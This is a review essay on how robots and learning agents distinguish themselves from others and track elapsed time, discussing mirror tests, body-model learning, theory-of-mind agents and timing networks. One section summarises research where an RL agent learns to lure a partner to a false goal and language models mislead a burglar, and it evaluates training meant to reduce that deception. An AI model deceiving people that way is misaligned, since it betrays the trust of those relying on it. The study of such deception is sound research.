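The start of a movement is especially useful for distinguishing "self" from "animate other." Nico moved for about one second in every five, and the program processed about nine frames per second. If the object starts moving in the same frame as Nico's motors, the probability of that motion is 0.73 under "self" but only about 0.13 under "animate other," because a hidden motor could have started in any frame. A few frames into the movement, the two explanations make similar predictions.

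In all 20 trials, the program classified Nico's mirror image as "self" after one complete arm movement, and the experimenter as "animate other", whether he was sitting almost still or juggling. Gold and Scassellati's previous method, which resembled the one in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, relied on the delay between action and visible motion. It made more errors when a person moved at the same time as the robot. According to Stoytchev, the 2009 journal version of the three-way comparison also worked when a person tried to mimic the robot.

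Stoytchev's robot arm learned that its visible movements began about 1.03 seconds after a command. It then classified a coloured marker as "self" if the marker usually moved after a command with a delay within 25% of that figure, and seldom moved at other times. It correctly classified all six markers on its own body and six on a second arm that Stoytchev had added to the video. It also classified five of the six markers in a live television image of itself as "self".

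### A robot at a mirror

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, also used the position of the moving hand. Their humanoid, TIAGo, waved its arm in front of a mirror while a neural network learned to predict from the arm's joint angles where the hand would appear in the image. A second network, trained beforehand, checked whether the direction of visible motion matched the arm's movement. Small prediction errors raised the estimated probability that the robot was seeing itself, and large ones lowered it.

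The researchers placed TIAGo at ten random positions in front of the mirror and ran ten trials at each. It recognised itself in all 100 trials, but only after a short period of learning at the mirror. When it faced a similar robot that made the same movements with different random pauses, it could not learn to predict the position of the other robot's hand and correctly classified that robot as not itself. It also distinguished itself from a person who tried to copy it.

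*BrainCog* (2022) describes a harder version of the task, in which three identical robots move in front of one mirror and each has to pick out its own reflection. Each robot first learns how its arm's angle relates to the angle it sees, then chooses the reflection whose movement best fits its prediction.

None of these is the full mirror test from animal research, in which a chimpanzee uses its reflection to reach for a spot of dye on its face. To pass, the animal must also notice a change in its appearance and relate a place in the mirror to a place on its body. Gold and Scassellati argue that even the full test may measure how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback, rather than self-awareness. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) adds that designers had largely engineered self-recognition into most earlier robots.

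### Matching posture to an outline

In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (June 2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues used this kind of matching to learn a model of a whole body. Their robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, stood about two metres from a fixed colour camera. An existing segmentation model, SAM 3, traced the outlines of the bodies in each image. Every example contained two outlines, one of the robot and one of a person or another robot, with no label to show which was which.

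One network turns the 29 joint angles and the direction the robot faces into a list of 16 numbers, f. Another turns each outline into a list of the same length, g_1 or g_2. The program leaves out the robot's location and rescales the outlines, so it has to compare postures, not positions or sizes. The similarity between the joint readings and outline k is

s_k = f · g_k

and the program chooses the outline with the higher similarity.

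The difficulty is training these networks without knowing the right answer. Chen and colleagues' solution is contrastive training, which rewards a network for giving matching pairs similar codes and mismatched pairs different ones. The program knows that the joint readings at a given moment match one of the two outlines in the image from that moment. They probably match neither outline in an image from another time. It therefore combines the two outlines into one code for the whole image,

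b = α_1 g_1 + α_2 g_2

where the weights α_k add up to 1 and strongly favour the outline with the higher similarity:

α_k = exp(s_k/0.003) / (exp(s_1/0.003) + exp(s_2/0.003))

With similarities of 0.80 and 0.79, for example, the first outline gets about 97% of the weight. Training then rewards the networks for using the joint readings to identify which image in a batch of 32 was taken at the same moment. The other body's posture is unrelated to the readings, so the networks can succeed consistently only by giving most of the weight to the robot's own outline.

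Chen and colleagues trained and tested the networks separately on 25,667 real images of the robot with a person and 9,000 simulated images of two identical robots. On held-out images, the method chose the right outline 99.69% of the time when the robot was beside a person and 99.50% when it was beside an identical robot, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the robot appeared beside a person, the networks could in principle have learned to recognise the robot's shape and ignore the joint angles. The result with identical robots is better evidence that the networks matched joint angles to the image, because shape alone cannot identify the right robot. But those images came from a simulator, and the researchers drew the two robots' postures at random from separate pools, whereas real robots that work together would often move in related ways.

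The method is also sensitive to its settings. With a person beside the robot, accuracy was 99.69% with codes of 16 numbers, 75.38% with 8 and 93.40% with 32. Replacing 0.003 with 0.3 in the weights, which makes them nearly equal, reduced accuracy to 68.84%. The 99.69% is the best result in these comparisons, so it may be slightly too high if the researchers chose the settings using the same images.

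### The vision-language baselines

Chen and colleagues gave the same task to four vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models received the scene and the joint angles but no training on this robot. The table also includes a version of the researchers' own method that averages the two outlines' similarity scores:

| | Beside a person | Beside an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
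| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| Trained, averaging the scores | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| Trained, full method | 99.69% | 99.50% |

Chen and colleagues describe the vision-language models as at chance or only marginally above it, but LLaVA scored 77.02%, which is 27 points above chance and higher than the score of their own averaging method. LLaVA may have been choosing the outline that looked like a robot, since its advantage disappeared when both candidates were robots.

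Without practice, the four vision-language models did poorly at connecting a set of joint angles with a visible body. This does not establish the researchers' broader conclusion that current vision-language models cannot do it. The trained networks had learned from thousands of images of this robot paired with its joint readings. Without such experience, even a person might struggle to tell from 29 numbers which way each joint bends. A fairer comparison would give the vision-language models matched examples first, or train them on the same data.

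### From the right outline to a body model

The chosen outlines then serve as training data for an occupancy field, which predicts the space the robot fills in any posture. To find out how much this model depends on choosing the right body, the researchers replaced some of the robot's outlines with the other body's and retrained it. They measured the overlap between predicted and true outlines as intersection over union:

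| Correct outlines in training | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.107 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 100% | 0.902 |
| Chosen by the trained networks | 0.902 |

The networks' choices worked as well for this purpose as perfect labels. When a few outlines were wrong, the model began to predict a faint second body where the other one stood, and when half were wrong, it no longer separated the two bodies.

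The steep drop between 60% and 50% is probably partly due to how the researchers scored the model. Training on squared error pushes each prediction towards the average label, so a point that the robot fills gets a value near 0.5 when half the outlines are wrong. The overlap score counts only points above 0.5. The squared error rose more gradually, from 0.0191 to 0.0280.

The physical robot used a model of its left hand to reach for a small night-light that a person had placed on a table. It succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. A trial counted as a success if the centre of the hand came within 10 cm of the light, which was close enough to switch it on because the hand is about 14 cm long. When the robot had to reach through a round hole in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14 trials.

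Chen and colleagues describe the robot as having no prior knowledge of its body. It had no description of its links or outward appearance, but the designers grouped its joints into torso, arms and legs, calibrated the camera, and supplied a segmentation model that could already outline objects. Nobody labelled the robot's outline, but the ability to distinguish self from other was also built in, because the training objective directly rewards matching joint readings to images. *Raising Body Ownership in End-to-End Visuomotor Policy Learning via Robot-Centric Pooling* (2024) reports that this ability had not yet been shown to develop by itself in robot policies trained end to end, from camera images and joint readings to actions.

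### Copying, stillness and delay

A partner that copies the robot weakens the cue that all these methods rely on. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself. Chen and colleagues' method compares posture in a single image, so it could barely distinguish two identical robots in the same posture and facing the same way. If the partner copied the robot throughout training, either outline would satisfy the training objective. A person copying the robot, or being copied by it, would cause less confusion because their outlines differ in shape. But the person's posture would still be related to the robot's joint readings, which would weaken the training signal.

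A copier that lags behind is easier to detect by timing, provided the robot already knows its own delay. Stoytchev tested a simulated copier that moved 0.66 seconds after his robot. When given its correct delay of 1.035 seconds, the robot rejected all six of the copier's markers. When it had to learn its delay while the copier was moving, its estimate was 1.36 seconds, which fell between its own delay and the copier's.

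A still robot provides no timing evidence. Under Gold and Scassellati's learned probabilities, each second in which neither the motors nor the object moves cuts the odds of "self" relative to "inanimate" by more than half. Chen and colleagues' trained networks can identify a motionless robot if its posture differs from the other body's. The networks could not learn this from a robot that hardly moved, because training would treat images from different times as mismatches even though they showed the same posture.

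Delayed video can cause the opposite problem, in which the robot fails to recognise itself. Stoytchev's robot accepted movements as its own if they came between 0.776 and 1.294 seconds after a command, so an extra delay of about 0.3 seconds would make it classify most of its own movements as another's. For Chen and colleagues' method, the effect would depend on how far the robot moved during the delay. If it moved slowly, the old outline would still be close to the current joint angles, but if it moved fast, the other body could be a better match. Their program always chooses one of the two outlines, so it would choose one even if the robot were out of view.

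The methods also differ in what they count as the robot's own. Stoytchev's "self" depends on what the robot's commands affect, as does the controllable state that Lamb and colleagues' encoder learns, whereas Chen and colleagues' depends on what the robot's joint sensors measure. If someone lifted the robot's arm while its motors were off, Stoytchev's program would count the movement as evidence against "self" because no command preceded it, but Chen and colleagues' program would still match the arm to its joint readings.

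## Self and other in agents trained together

The robots had to find out which visible body was their own, but agents that train together in a simulator usually receive that information as an input. Their harder problem is to infer the other agents' goals. An agent receives its own goal as an input or through its reward, but its only evidence of another agent's goal is what that agent does or communicates.

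### Hidden goals and identity labels

In some training methods, each agent treats the others as part of the environment. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the example of independent Q-learning.

This is a handicap when the best action depends on a goal that the environment doesn't reveal. Suppose two agents share a room with five doors, and each door stays open only while an agent stands on its switch. One agent's goal is to go through a particular door. The other has to choose a switch, but the map looks the same whichever door is the goal, so it can infer the goal only from its partner's movements.

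Agents that share a network also need something to tell them apart. A network given the same input and memory produces the same action probabilities, so two agents that see only an unlabelled map of the room will act alike even if they stand in different places. Designers can mark one figure as the agent's own, add an identity number to the input, or centre each agent's view on its own position. The network then doesn't have to discover which figure it controls, as it would with De Freitas and colleagues' screen of identical figures.

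### Running one's own policy with a guessed goal

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that use a single network both to act and to interpret others. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, an agent looks for the goal that would have led it to act as the other agent did. Its policy is

π(a | s_self, z_self, z̃_other)

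where s_self is the map with the agent's own location marked, z_self is its goal, and z̃_other is its current guess at the other agent's goal.

When the other agent takes an action a_other, the first agent runs the same network from the other's side. It marks the other's location as the acting one and swaps the two goals, so that the guess goes where the acting agent's goal belongs. It then computes

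L = −log π(a_other | s_other, z̃_other, z_self)

which is low if the network would probably have chosen the same action with the guessed goal. Gradient descent changes the guess to reduce L and leaves the weights alone. The agent usually makes ten such updates after each action it observes, then passes the likeliest goal to its policy and chooses its next move. The weights change only at the end of an episode, when reinforcement learning adjusts them to earn the agent more reward.

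Suppose the possible goals are orange, cyan and red coins, and the other agent steps left, towards a cyan coin. Under its own policy, the first agent would step left from that position with probability 0.6 if its goal were cyan, and 0.2 if it were orange or red. Starting from equal probabilities, Bayes' rule gives cyan a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 60%. A second such step raises this to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 82%. Self Other-Modeling follows a gradient instead of applying Bayes' rule, but it also favours goals that make the observed actions likely and carries its guess over from step to step.

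As a simplification, the agent enters its own true goal where the policy expects a guess about the other player's goal. It therefore models the other player as already knowing the agent's goal, although neither player knows the other's goal when the games begin.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three games on small grids. In the coin game, each partner has a colour that the other can't see. If the pair collects A coins of one partner's colour, B of the other's and C of a third colour, both partners receive

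A² + B² − C²

With three coins of each wanted colour, the reward is 18. One more coin of the partner's colour raises it to 25, while a coin of the third colour lowers it to 17. Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected more coins of the partner's colour than of the third, and earned more than three baseline agents that did not estimate the partner's goal. The baselines collected these two colours equally often. Two of them had learned to predict the partner's next action with about 50% accuracy, but this did not help them choose the right coins.

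In a second game, opponents competed for the ingredients of their recipes. Agents with Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the baselines, which won about 15–20%, but lost by a large margin to an agent that received its opponent's true goal. The method's advantage was smaller in the third game, the one with doors and switches, partly because an agent must learn both roles before it can use its own policy to predict its partner's behaviour.

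Across the three games, the agents identified the other's goal in about 60–80% of episodes, counting only guesses that stayed correct until the end. The method assumes the other player acts much as the agent itself would. Raileanu and colleagues leave players with different abilities or strategies to future work. *EpiAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, which learn to guess other agents' private information from how well each guess predicts what happens next. During training, the same model plays every agent, so the assumption of similarity holds by design.

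### A separate network that models others

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained an observer network, the ToMnet, that watches other agents and never acts. Its first part turns each past episode τ_j of an agent's behaviour into a list of numbers and adds the lists up:

e_char = Σ_j f(τ_j)

This sum represents the agent's character. A second part summarises the agent's state of mind from the current episode so far, and a third uses both representations to predict the agent's next action, which object it will take, and where it will go.

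In one experiment, the observed agents were blind, sighted without memory, or sighted with memory. The ToMnet could infer each agent's type from its past behaviour alone. It predicted, for instance, that a blind agent would walk until it hit a wall and then turn. It also separated the sighted agents without memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference the researchers had not known about.

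Another experiment tested whether the ToMnet could predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs. Objects in the grid sometimes swapped places when an agent reached an intermediate target. An agent that saw only the 5-by-5 block of cells around it could miss the swap and at first act as if nothing had moved. The ToMnet saw the whole grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that it passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether an observer expects someone to look for an object where they last saw it. The network can therefore predict behaviour that follows from a false belief, but it might do so with a rule about how agents move after distant swaps, without representing the belief separately.

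The ToMnet has no location or goal in the grid, so it can model others without a model of itself. It can also learn about agents that differ from any it has to imitate. An agent with Self Other-Modeling doesn't need a second network to model others, but if it saw the whole map, it would interpret a blind partner's movements as if the partner could see the map too.

### What agents' memories contain about their partners

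Both methods build in a model of others. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for such a model in agents trained only to play the cooking game Overcooked. Each agent worked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and it could tell its partner which of these tasks to do.

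Linear probes on the agent's recurrent state could not predict the partner's speeds at the start of an episode, but became more accurate as the two worked together. The probes were most accurate on agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them, and least accurate on agents that had trained with varied partners but could not direct them. Accuracy on agents trained with a single partner was in between. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents develop models of their partners when they can influence what those partners do.

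Some of this difference may reflect the agents' own decisions. The policy computes its orders from the recurrent state, so if an agent sends fast servers to serve, its recurrent state must encode that order, and a probe could use the order to predict the partner's speed. Comparing only moments when agents give the same order would test this. The experimenters also did not edit the recurrent state to see whether the orders changed.

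The agents' behaviour is further evidence that they adapt. When the experimenters swapped a partner for one with the opposite strengths halfway through an episode, soup production recovered and the agent changed its orders. In another version, agents sensed only their own cell, their heading and what they were holding, and their partners varied in how randomly they acted. These "blind" agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

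Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, probed for facts about both self and partner. Each of their two recurrent agents has a private state, 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step, it must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. The correct action for the partner's state is

(partner's state + own context + time step) mod 3

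where the context is another number that only the agent sees. The two agents can send each other one of six tokens per step, or stay silent. Linear probes decoded an agent's own state throughout the episode, while accuracy for the partner's state rose from chance to nearly perfect by step 2.

### When the difference is only an input slot

Wu and Xiao's agents distinguish their own state from their partner's message, but they never have to work out which is about themselves, because each arrives through a separate set of input units. The network can learn a different use for each set, as it might for a temperature sensor and a clock.

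The same is true of Self Other-Modeling. Swapping the goals and the location marker makes the network compute the other player's action instead of the agent's own. The network has learned two roles, the player who is acting and the player who is not, and the input determines which agent has which role. This assignment affects behaviour, so it works as a self-other distinction, but the designers supply it at every step. Board-game models that code pieces as "mine" or "yours" raise a similar question.

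If swapping the contents of an agent's input slots is enough to exchange self and other, the agent distinguishes the two only by input slot. To test whether it can distinguish them in another way, experimenters can remove the fixed slots, so that the agent has to identify itself from its actions or memory.

Wu and Xiao designed such a test for self-monitoring. In their main version, an agent receives an echo of its own last message, which the environment replaces with a random token 25% of the time. Speaking costs a little reward, so an agent has reason to stay silent unless a message is useful. They measured

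P(speaks | corrupted echo) − P(speaks | clean echo)

and report that agents learned to detect a mismatch between the echo and the message they had meant to send. But the echo has its own input line, which marks it as the agent's message. In one control, this line carries the agent's message from another episode, so a response to it cannot depend on what the agent has just sent. In another control, both agents' messages arrive in a random order, without labels. To notice an error there, an agent has to compare the messages with its memory of what it meant to send, much as Chen and colleagues' robot compared outlines with its joint readings.

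### Activity that two agents share

Researchers can also compare the activity of two networks while their agents interact. A team led by Weizhe Hong and Jonathan Kao did this with mice and artificial agents in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Nature, 2025). According to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the team recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of interacting mice and divided the activity into a shared subspace, which contains patterns synchronised between the two animals, and a unique subspace, which contains activity specific to each one. Using the same analysis, they found shared activity in artificial agents that had learned to interact.

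One common way to find shared activity is to choose a weighted sum of each network's units, u·x_t and w·y_t, so that the two sums rise and fall together as closely as possible. Suppose one agent encodes its own turns, and its partner also encodes them in order to follow. The turns then belong to the shared subspace, although they are about self for the first agent and about the other for its partner. Shared and unique activity therefore do not correspond to self and other. UCLA Health's account fits this example, since it attributes the shared activity to each individual's representation of the other's actions, and not simply to coordinated behaviour.

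When the researchers disrupted the shared activity in the artificial agents, social behaviour fell substantially. UCLA Health describes this as direct evidence that synchronised patterns cause social interaction. The result is good evidence that the agents use the information in those patterns, but disrupting an agent's record of its partner's movements would impair their interaction even if synchrony itself had no effect. Testing an agent with a scripted partner that moves in the same way, but has no network to synchronise with, would help to separate the two explanations.

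### Self-other overlap in a game of deception

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) compare a network's state when its input refers to the network with its state when the input refers to another. They hoped that making these states more alike would reduce deception, partly because studies of people link such overlap to empathy.

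In their reinforcement learning game, a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows blue. Experimenters trained one blue agent to lure red to the false landmark and another with no reward for doing so. To measure overlap, they waited until red was out of range, when the two inputs for red's position are zero, and recorded the blue network's 128 hidden units. They then filled in a nearby position for red, left the other eight inputs unchanged and recorded the units again. The distance is

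D = (1/128) Σ_k (A_self,k − A_other,k)²

and a smaller distance means more overlap. The average distance was larger for the deceptive agent. It distinguished the two agents with 94% accuracy from 100–500 episodes per run, and with 100% accuracy from larger samples.

Here the self and other inputs differ in two numbers. The honest agent had no incentive to respond to red, so its activity should change little when red appears, while the deceptive agent had to respond to red to lure it away. A blue agent rewarded for guiding red safely would also have to respond, and might look just as "deceptive" by this measure.

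Carauleanu and colleagues then trained the deceptive agent to reduce the distance, with a second penalty for moving differently from the original agent on the same observation. It was still rewarded for deception, but its behaviour came to resemble the honest agent's. This may be because the network's output depends only on its last hidden layer. If activity there is the same with and without red, blue moves as if red were absent and, with nobody to lure, heads for the goal. The agent may have become honest by ignoring red, without treating red's interests as its own.

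### What overlap training did to language models

Carauleanu and colleagues tested three language models on a story in which the model and a burglar, Bob, both want an expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in, and pointing him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. The researchers trained each model on pairs of prompts. For example, in one prompt "you" plan a theft and recommend a room to yourself, and in the other Bob plans the theft and you recommend a room to him. The training aimed to reduce the mean squared difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, measured at the output of one attention layer.

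The table gives results before and after training. The distance is an average over the MLP layers, which process each token separately. In the belief test, the model has to say where Bob thinks an object is after he and the model have seen it in different places.

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Self-other distance | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.527 → 0.527 | 0.593 → 0.315 |
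| Correct on Bob's belief | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95.2% |
| General ability (MT-Bench) | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

Asking the untrained models to be honest made almost no difference. After training, the two larger models also stopped giving deceptive answers in a story about a treasure hunt, but Mistral still gave them almost 100% of the time.

Gemma's distance didn't change, so this measure doesn't track honesty reliably across models. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the distance in Gemma's attention layers, where it fell from 11 to 7.67. This second measure is closer to what the training targeted, but they used it only after the first showed no change.

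### Does a small distance mean lost information?

Many tasks require a network to distinguish itself from others, and training that brings its representations of self and other closer together might erase that distinction. A small distance between the representations does not prove that this has happened. Suppose two units have activity (1, 0) for self and (0, 1) for other, which gives a mean squared difference of 1. Shrinking all activity tenfold reduces the difference to 0.01, but without noise a linear probe can separate the two cases as well as before. If both cases instead produce (0.5, 0.5), the difference is zero and these units no longer distinguish self from other.

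Carauleanu and colleagues reply that they targeted a single layer with prompts specific to the task, and that the models still answered questions about Bob's beliefs. Information about who is asking can also bypass the targeted layer, because each layer of these models adds its output to a running total. Their reply is persuasive evidence that the models did not completely lose the distinction between self and other, but it rests on one kind of question. CalmeRys had the largest proportional fall in distance and was also the only model that became less accurate on that question. Testing with a probe whether each layer still encodes if a prompt concerns the model or Bob, before and after training, would measure any loss directly.

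The models may also have learned only to answer Bob as they would answer themselves, which is narrower than honesty. In the burglar story this appears honest, because the honest answer is the room that the model would recommend to itself. If Bob instead wanted the cheap object and asked where it was, the honest answer would be the other room.

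## Elapsed time and episode limits

In Wu and Xiao's game, the correct action depended on both the time step and the agents' private information. An agent can track three things about time: the length of an interval, such as the time since a light came on; how far the current episode has run; and when the episode will end.

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A stopwatch measures the time since someone started it, but doesn't show how much of the working day has passed. An agent that has counted t steps since the start of an episode knows how long the episode has run, but it must also know the limit, T, to work out that T − t steps remain. If every episode has the same limit, the agent can learn T in training, and a count from the start is then enough. If the limit varies, the agent also needs some indication of the current episode's limit.

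### Why a time limit changes what a position is worth

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain why the state should include the remaining time in any task that really ends after T steps. They describe such a task as a stack of T copies of the same world. Each action moves the agent into the next copy, and after the last copy the agent earns no more reward. Two moments that look the same are therefore different states if they belong to different copies.

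Suppose an agent in a corridor is five steps from a reward of 1. Its position is worth 1 if five steps remain in the episode, because it can just reach the reward, and 0 if only four remain. An agent that receives only its position has to give both cases the same value. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 0.5, which is wrong for both.

The error affects behaviour once the agent has a choice. Suppose a reward of 0.4 lies two steps away in the other direction, and collecting either reward ends the episode. An agent that knows the time takes the large reward when five steps remain and the small one when four remain, averaging 0.7. An agent that does not know the time expects 0.5 from walking towards the large reward and 0.4 from walking towards the small one, so it always walks towards the large reward and averages 0.5.

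The average also depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent learns to reach this position sooner, so that it has five steps left nine times out of ten, the value rises to 0.9 even though nothing in the corridor has changed. Pardo and colleagues point out that this makes old recorded experience misleading, which is a problem for the many algorithms that learn from it.

Most of these algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, which means that they update the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. If an action earns r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target y. For a task with a real time limit, the target is

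y = r, if the episode ends

y = r + γ v̂(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

Here v̂ is the current estimate of value, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The estimate takes the remaining time as an input, so it can give the position in the corridor a value of 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

The best action can depend on how much time is left, even when nothing else changes. In one of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a car waits behind a queue of traffic and earns a reward for reaching an exit. If it stays in line, it advances one slot half the time. If it overtakes, it advances one slot 80% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, and we can assume it otherwise stays where it is. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90,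 while overtaking first succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. An agent that received the remaining time learned to adjust its risks to it, while agents without this information settled on a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

In these experiments, Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the agent's input as a single number, so the agent didn't have to keep track of time itself. With this input, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward learned to throw itself forward just before the end of the episode, when a fall could no longer reduce its total reward.

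Agents without a clock often do well in tasks with time limits. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, and that some observations, such as the distance a robot has covered, happen to change with time. A good score in such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an internal clock.

### When the limit is only a training convenience

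Engineers who want a robot to walk indefinitely often still restart the simulation every few hundred steps so that the robot practises from many situations. The time limit is then not part of the task, so a position shortly before the cut-off is worth as much as the same position earlier in the episode.

The value estimate should therefore continue past the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues call their method partial-episode bootstrapping, and its target is

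y = r, if the task itself ends the episode, for example because the robot falls

y = r + γ v̂(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

The estimate no longer takes the remaining time as an input. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a cut-off stops the agent one step short of the reward in the corridor, just after an unrewarded move from two steps away. If the program treats the cut-off as a real ending, its target for the position two steps away is 0. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, which is correct for an agent that could have continued.

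Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot in this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. The dive at the finish would be a mistake here, because the robot would be lying on the ground when the task continued. The best policy doesn't depend on how much of the training episode remains, so the agent doesn't need to represent the time remaining.

### A counter in memory and a clock made of movement

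In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) studied how agents measure time without a clock in their input. They used a task from research on monkeys and people, in which the agent moves its gaze around a simulated screen. One flash starts an interval of between 10 and 100 frames, and a second ends it. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before looking at a target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval.

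An agent with an LSTM of 128 units performed almost perfectly, even on intervals it had not been trained on. Deverett and colleagues summarised the LSTM's activity by its first principal component, the weighted sum of unit activities that varies most. This sum resembled a counter, rising steadily between the flashes, then falling during the wait and returning to its starting value when the time was up.

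A second agent, which had no recurrent memory, also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, its gaze moved along a fixed path across the screen. The second flash sent it onto another path, which led to the target. The later the second flash came, the further the gaze had travelled and the longer it then took to reach the target. The agent was therefore using its gaze position to measure elapsed time. Deverett and colleagues compare this with rats that learned to time an interval by performing a stereotyped sequence of movements.

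This second agent shows how a probe for time can mislead. Its hidden units also distinguished between intervals, but a network that encodes only gaze position will do so if the gaze always follows the same path, because elapsed time can then be decoded from position. Even the agent with an LSTM shifted its gaze steadily towards the target while it waited, so it may have relied partly on its gaze to track time. Between the flashes it kept its gaze nearly still, which makes that phase better evidence of an internal counter.

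Deverett and colleagues also froze an LSTM's weights at random values and trained only the rest of the agent. This agent learned the task as well as the one with a trained LSTM. Apparently, a random recurrent network's state changes regularly enough over time that the layers around it can learn to use it as a clock.

### Time cells and the estimate of future reward

Neuroscientists have found two kinds of neuron that seem to mark time. Time cells are each active at a different moment during a delay. Ramping cells steadily increase or decrease their activity. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, looked for both in networks with 128 recurrent units. In one task, the agent had to report which of two stimuli lasted longer. In the other, it saw one of two stimuli and, after a delay, had to choose the one it had not seen, which requires memory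 but no timing.

Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks, though the duration task produced more ramping cells. Lin and colleagues could decode elapsed time equally well from networks trained on timing, memory and simple stimulus-response associations. They then applied their criteria to untrained networks, where almost every unit qualified as a time cell and none as a ramping cell. Time cells are therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned to keep time. Ramping cells are better evidence of learning, but they don't show that the task required timing.

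Lin and colleagues attribute the ramping units to the estimate of future reward. If a reward of 1 is due in n steps, its discounted value is γ^(n−1). With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.39 ten steps before the reward, 0.66 five steps before and 1 on the last step. To calculate this value correctly during a fixed delay, a network has to change its activity steadily as the reward approaches, even if the right action never depends on the time. When the researchers used separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value estimate, time cells and ramping cells appeared in the value network. The policy network had almost no ramping units, and its activity oscillated during the delay. Only some of the agents with separate networks learned the task, so the comparison is based on those.

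Time cells can also come from the architecture. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) trained agents with a different kind of recurrent memory, whose dynamics the designers set in advance to respond at different time scales. It reports that ten such agents averaged 88.1% accuracy at picking the longest of three stimuli, and that their units formed a sequence covering the whole interval. The paper attributes that sequence to the preset dynamics.

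### An agent that marks every fourth frame

*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to produce a rhythm. The agent watched a video one frame at a time and had to press a button on every fourth frame, for 20 frames. After training, the activity of most of the 256 units in its LSTM memory rose and fell once every four frames, and the units with the most influence on the button press oscillated most strongly. In a version of the task where a red frame signalled the start, the strong four-frame rhythm appeared only after that signal.

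The trained agent did not need the video to keep time, earning the maximum reward of 5 when the video was blank and 4.35 when its frames were randomly ordered. But agents trained from the start on blank, constant or random frames failed to learn the task. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that the agent needs coherent, changing input to develop its clock and then runs it internally.

The test on a blank video is good evidence of internal timing, because a network without memory would respond to identical frames the same way each time. The oscillations add less evidence than they seem to, because the action depends on a weighted sum of the LSTM's activity, so a network that presses a button every four frames must contain something that repeats every four frames. Measuring an interval is also different from tracking how far an episode has run, since a unit that repeats every four frames has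 the same activity on frame 4 as on frame 16.

### A memory that treats all durations alike

People and animals can learn about delays of very different lengths, and their timing errors grow roughly in proportion to the delay. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, built this property into an agent's memory. The first layer consists of units that fade at different rates:

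F_s(t) = e^(−s) F_s(t − 1) + f(t)

Here f(t) is the input and s sets how fast the unit fades. A second layer, whose weights the designers calculated in advance, combines the fading units into a row of time cells. Each cell is most active at a particular time after an event, and these times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the units peak 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps after an event. An event four steps ago activates the third unit most. If everything happens half as fast, the event is eight steps ago and activates the fourth unit most. Slowing events down shifts the pattern of activity along the units without changing its shape, so a task should be no harder to learn with long delays than with short ones.

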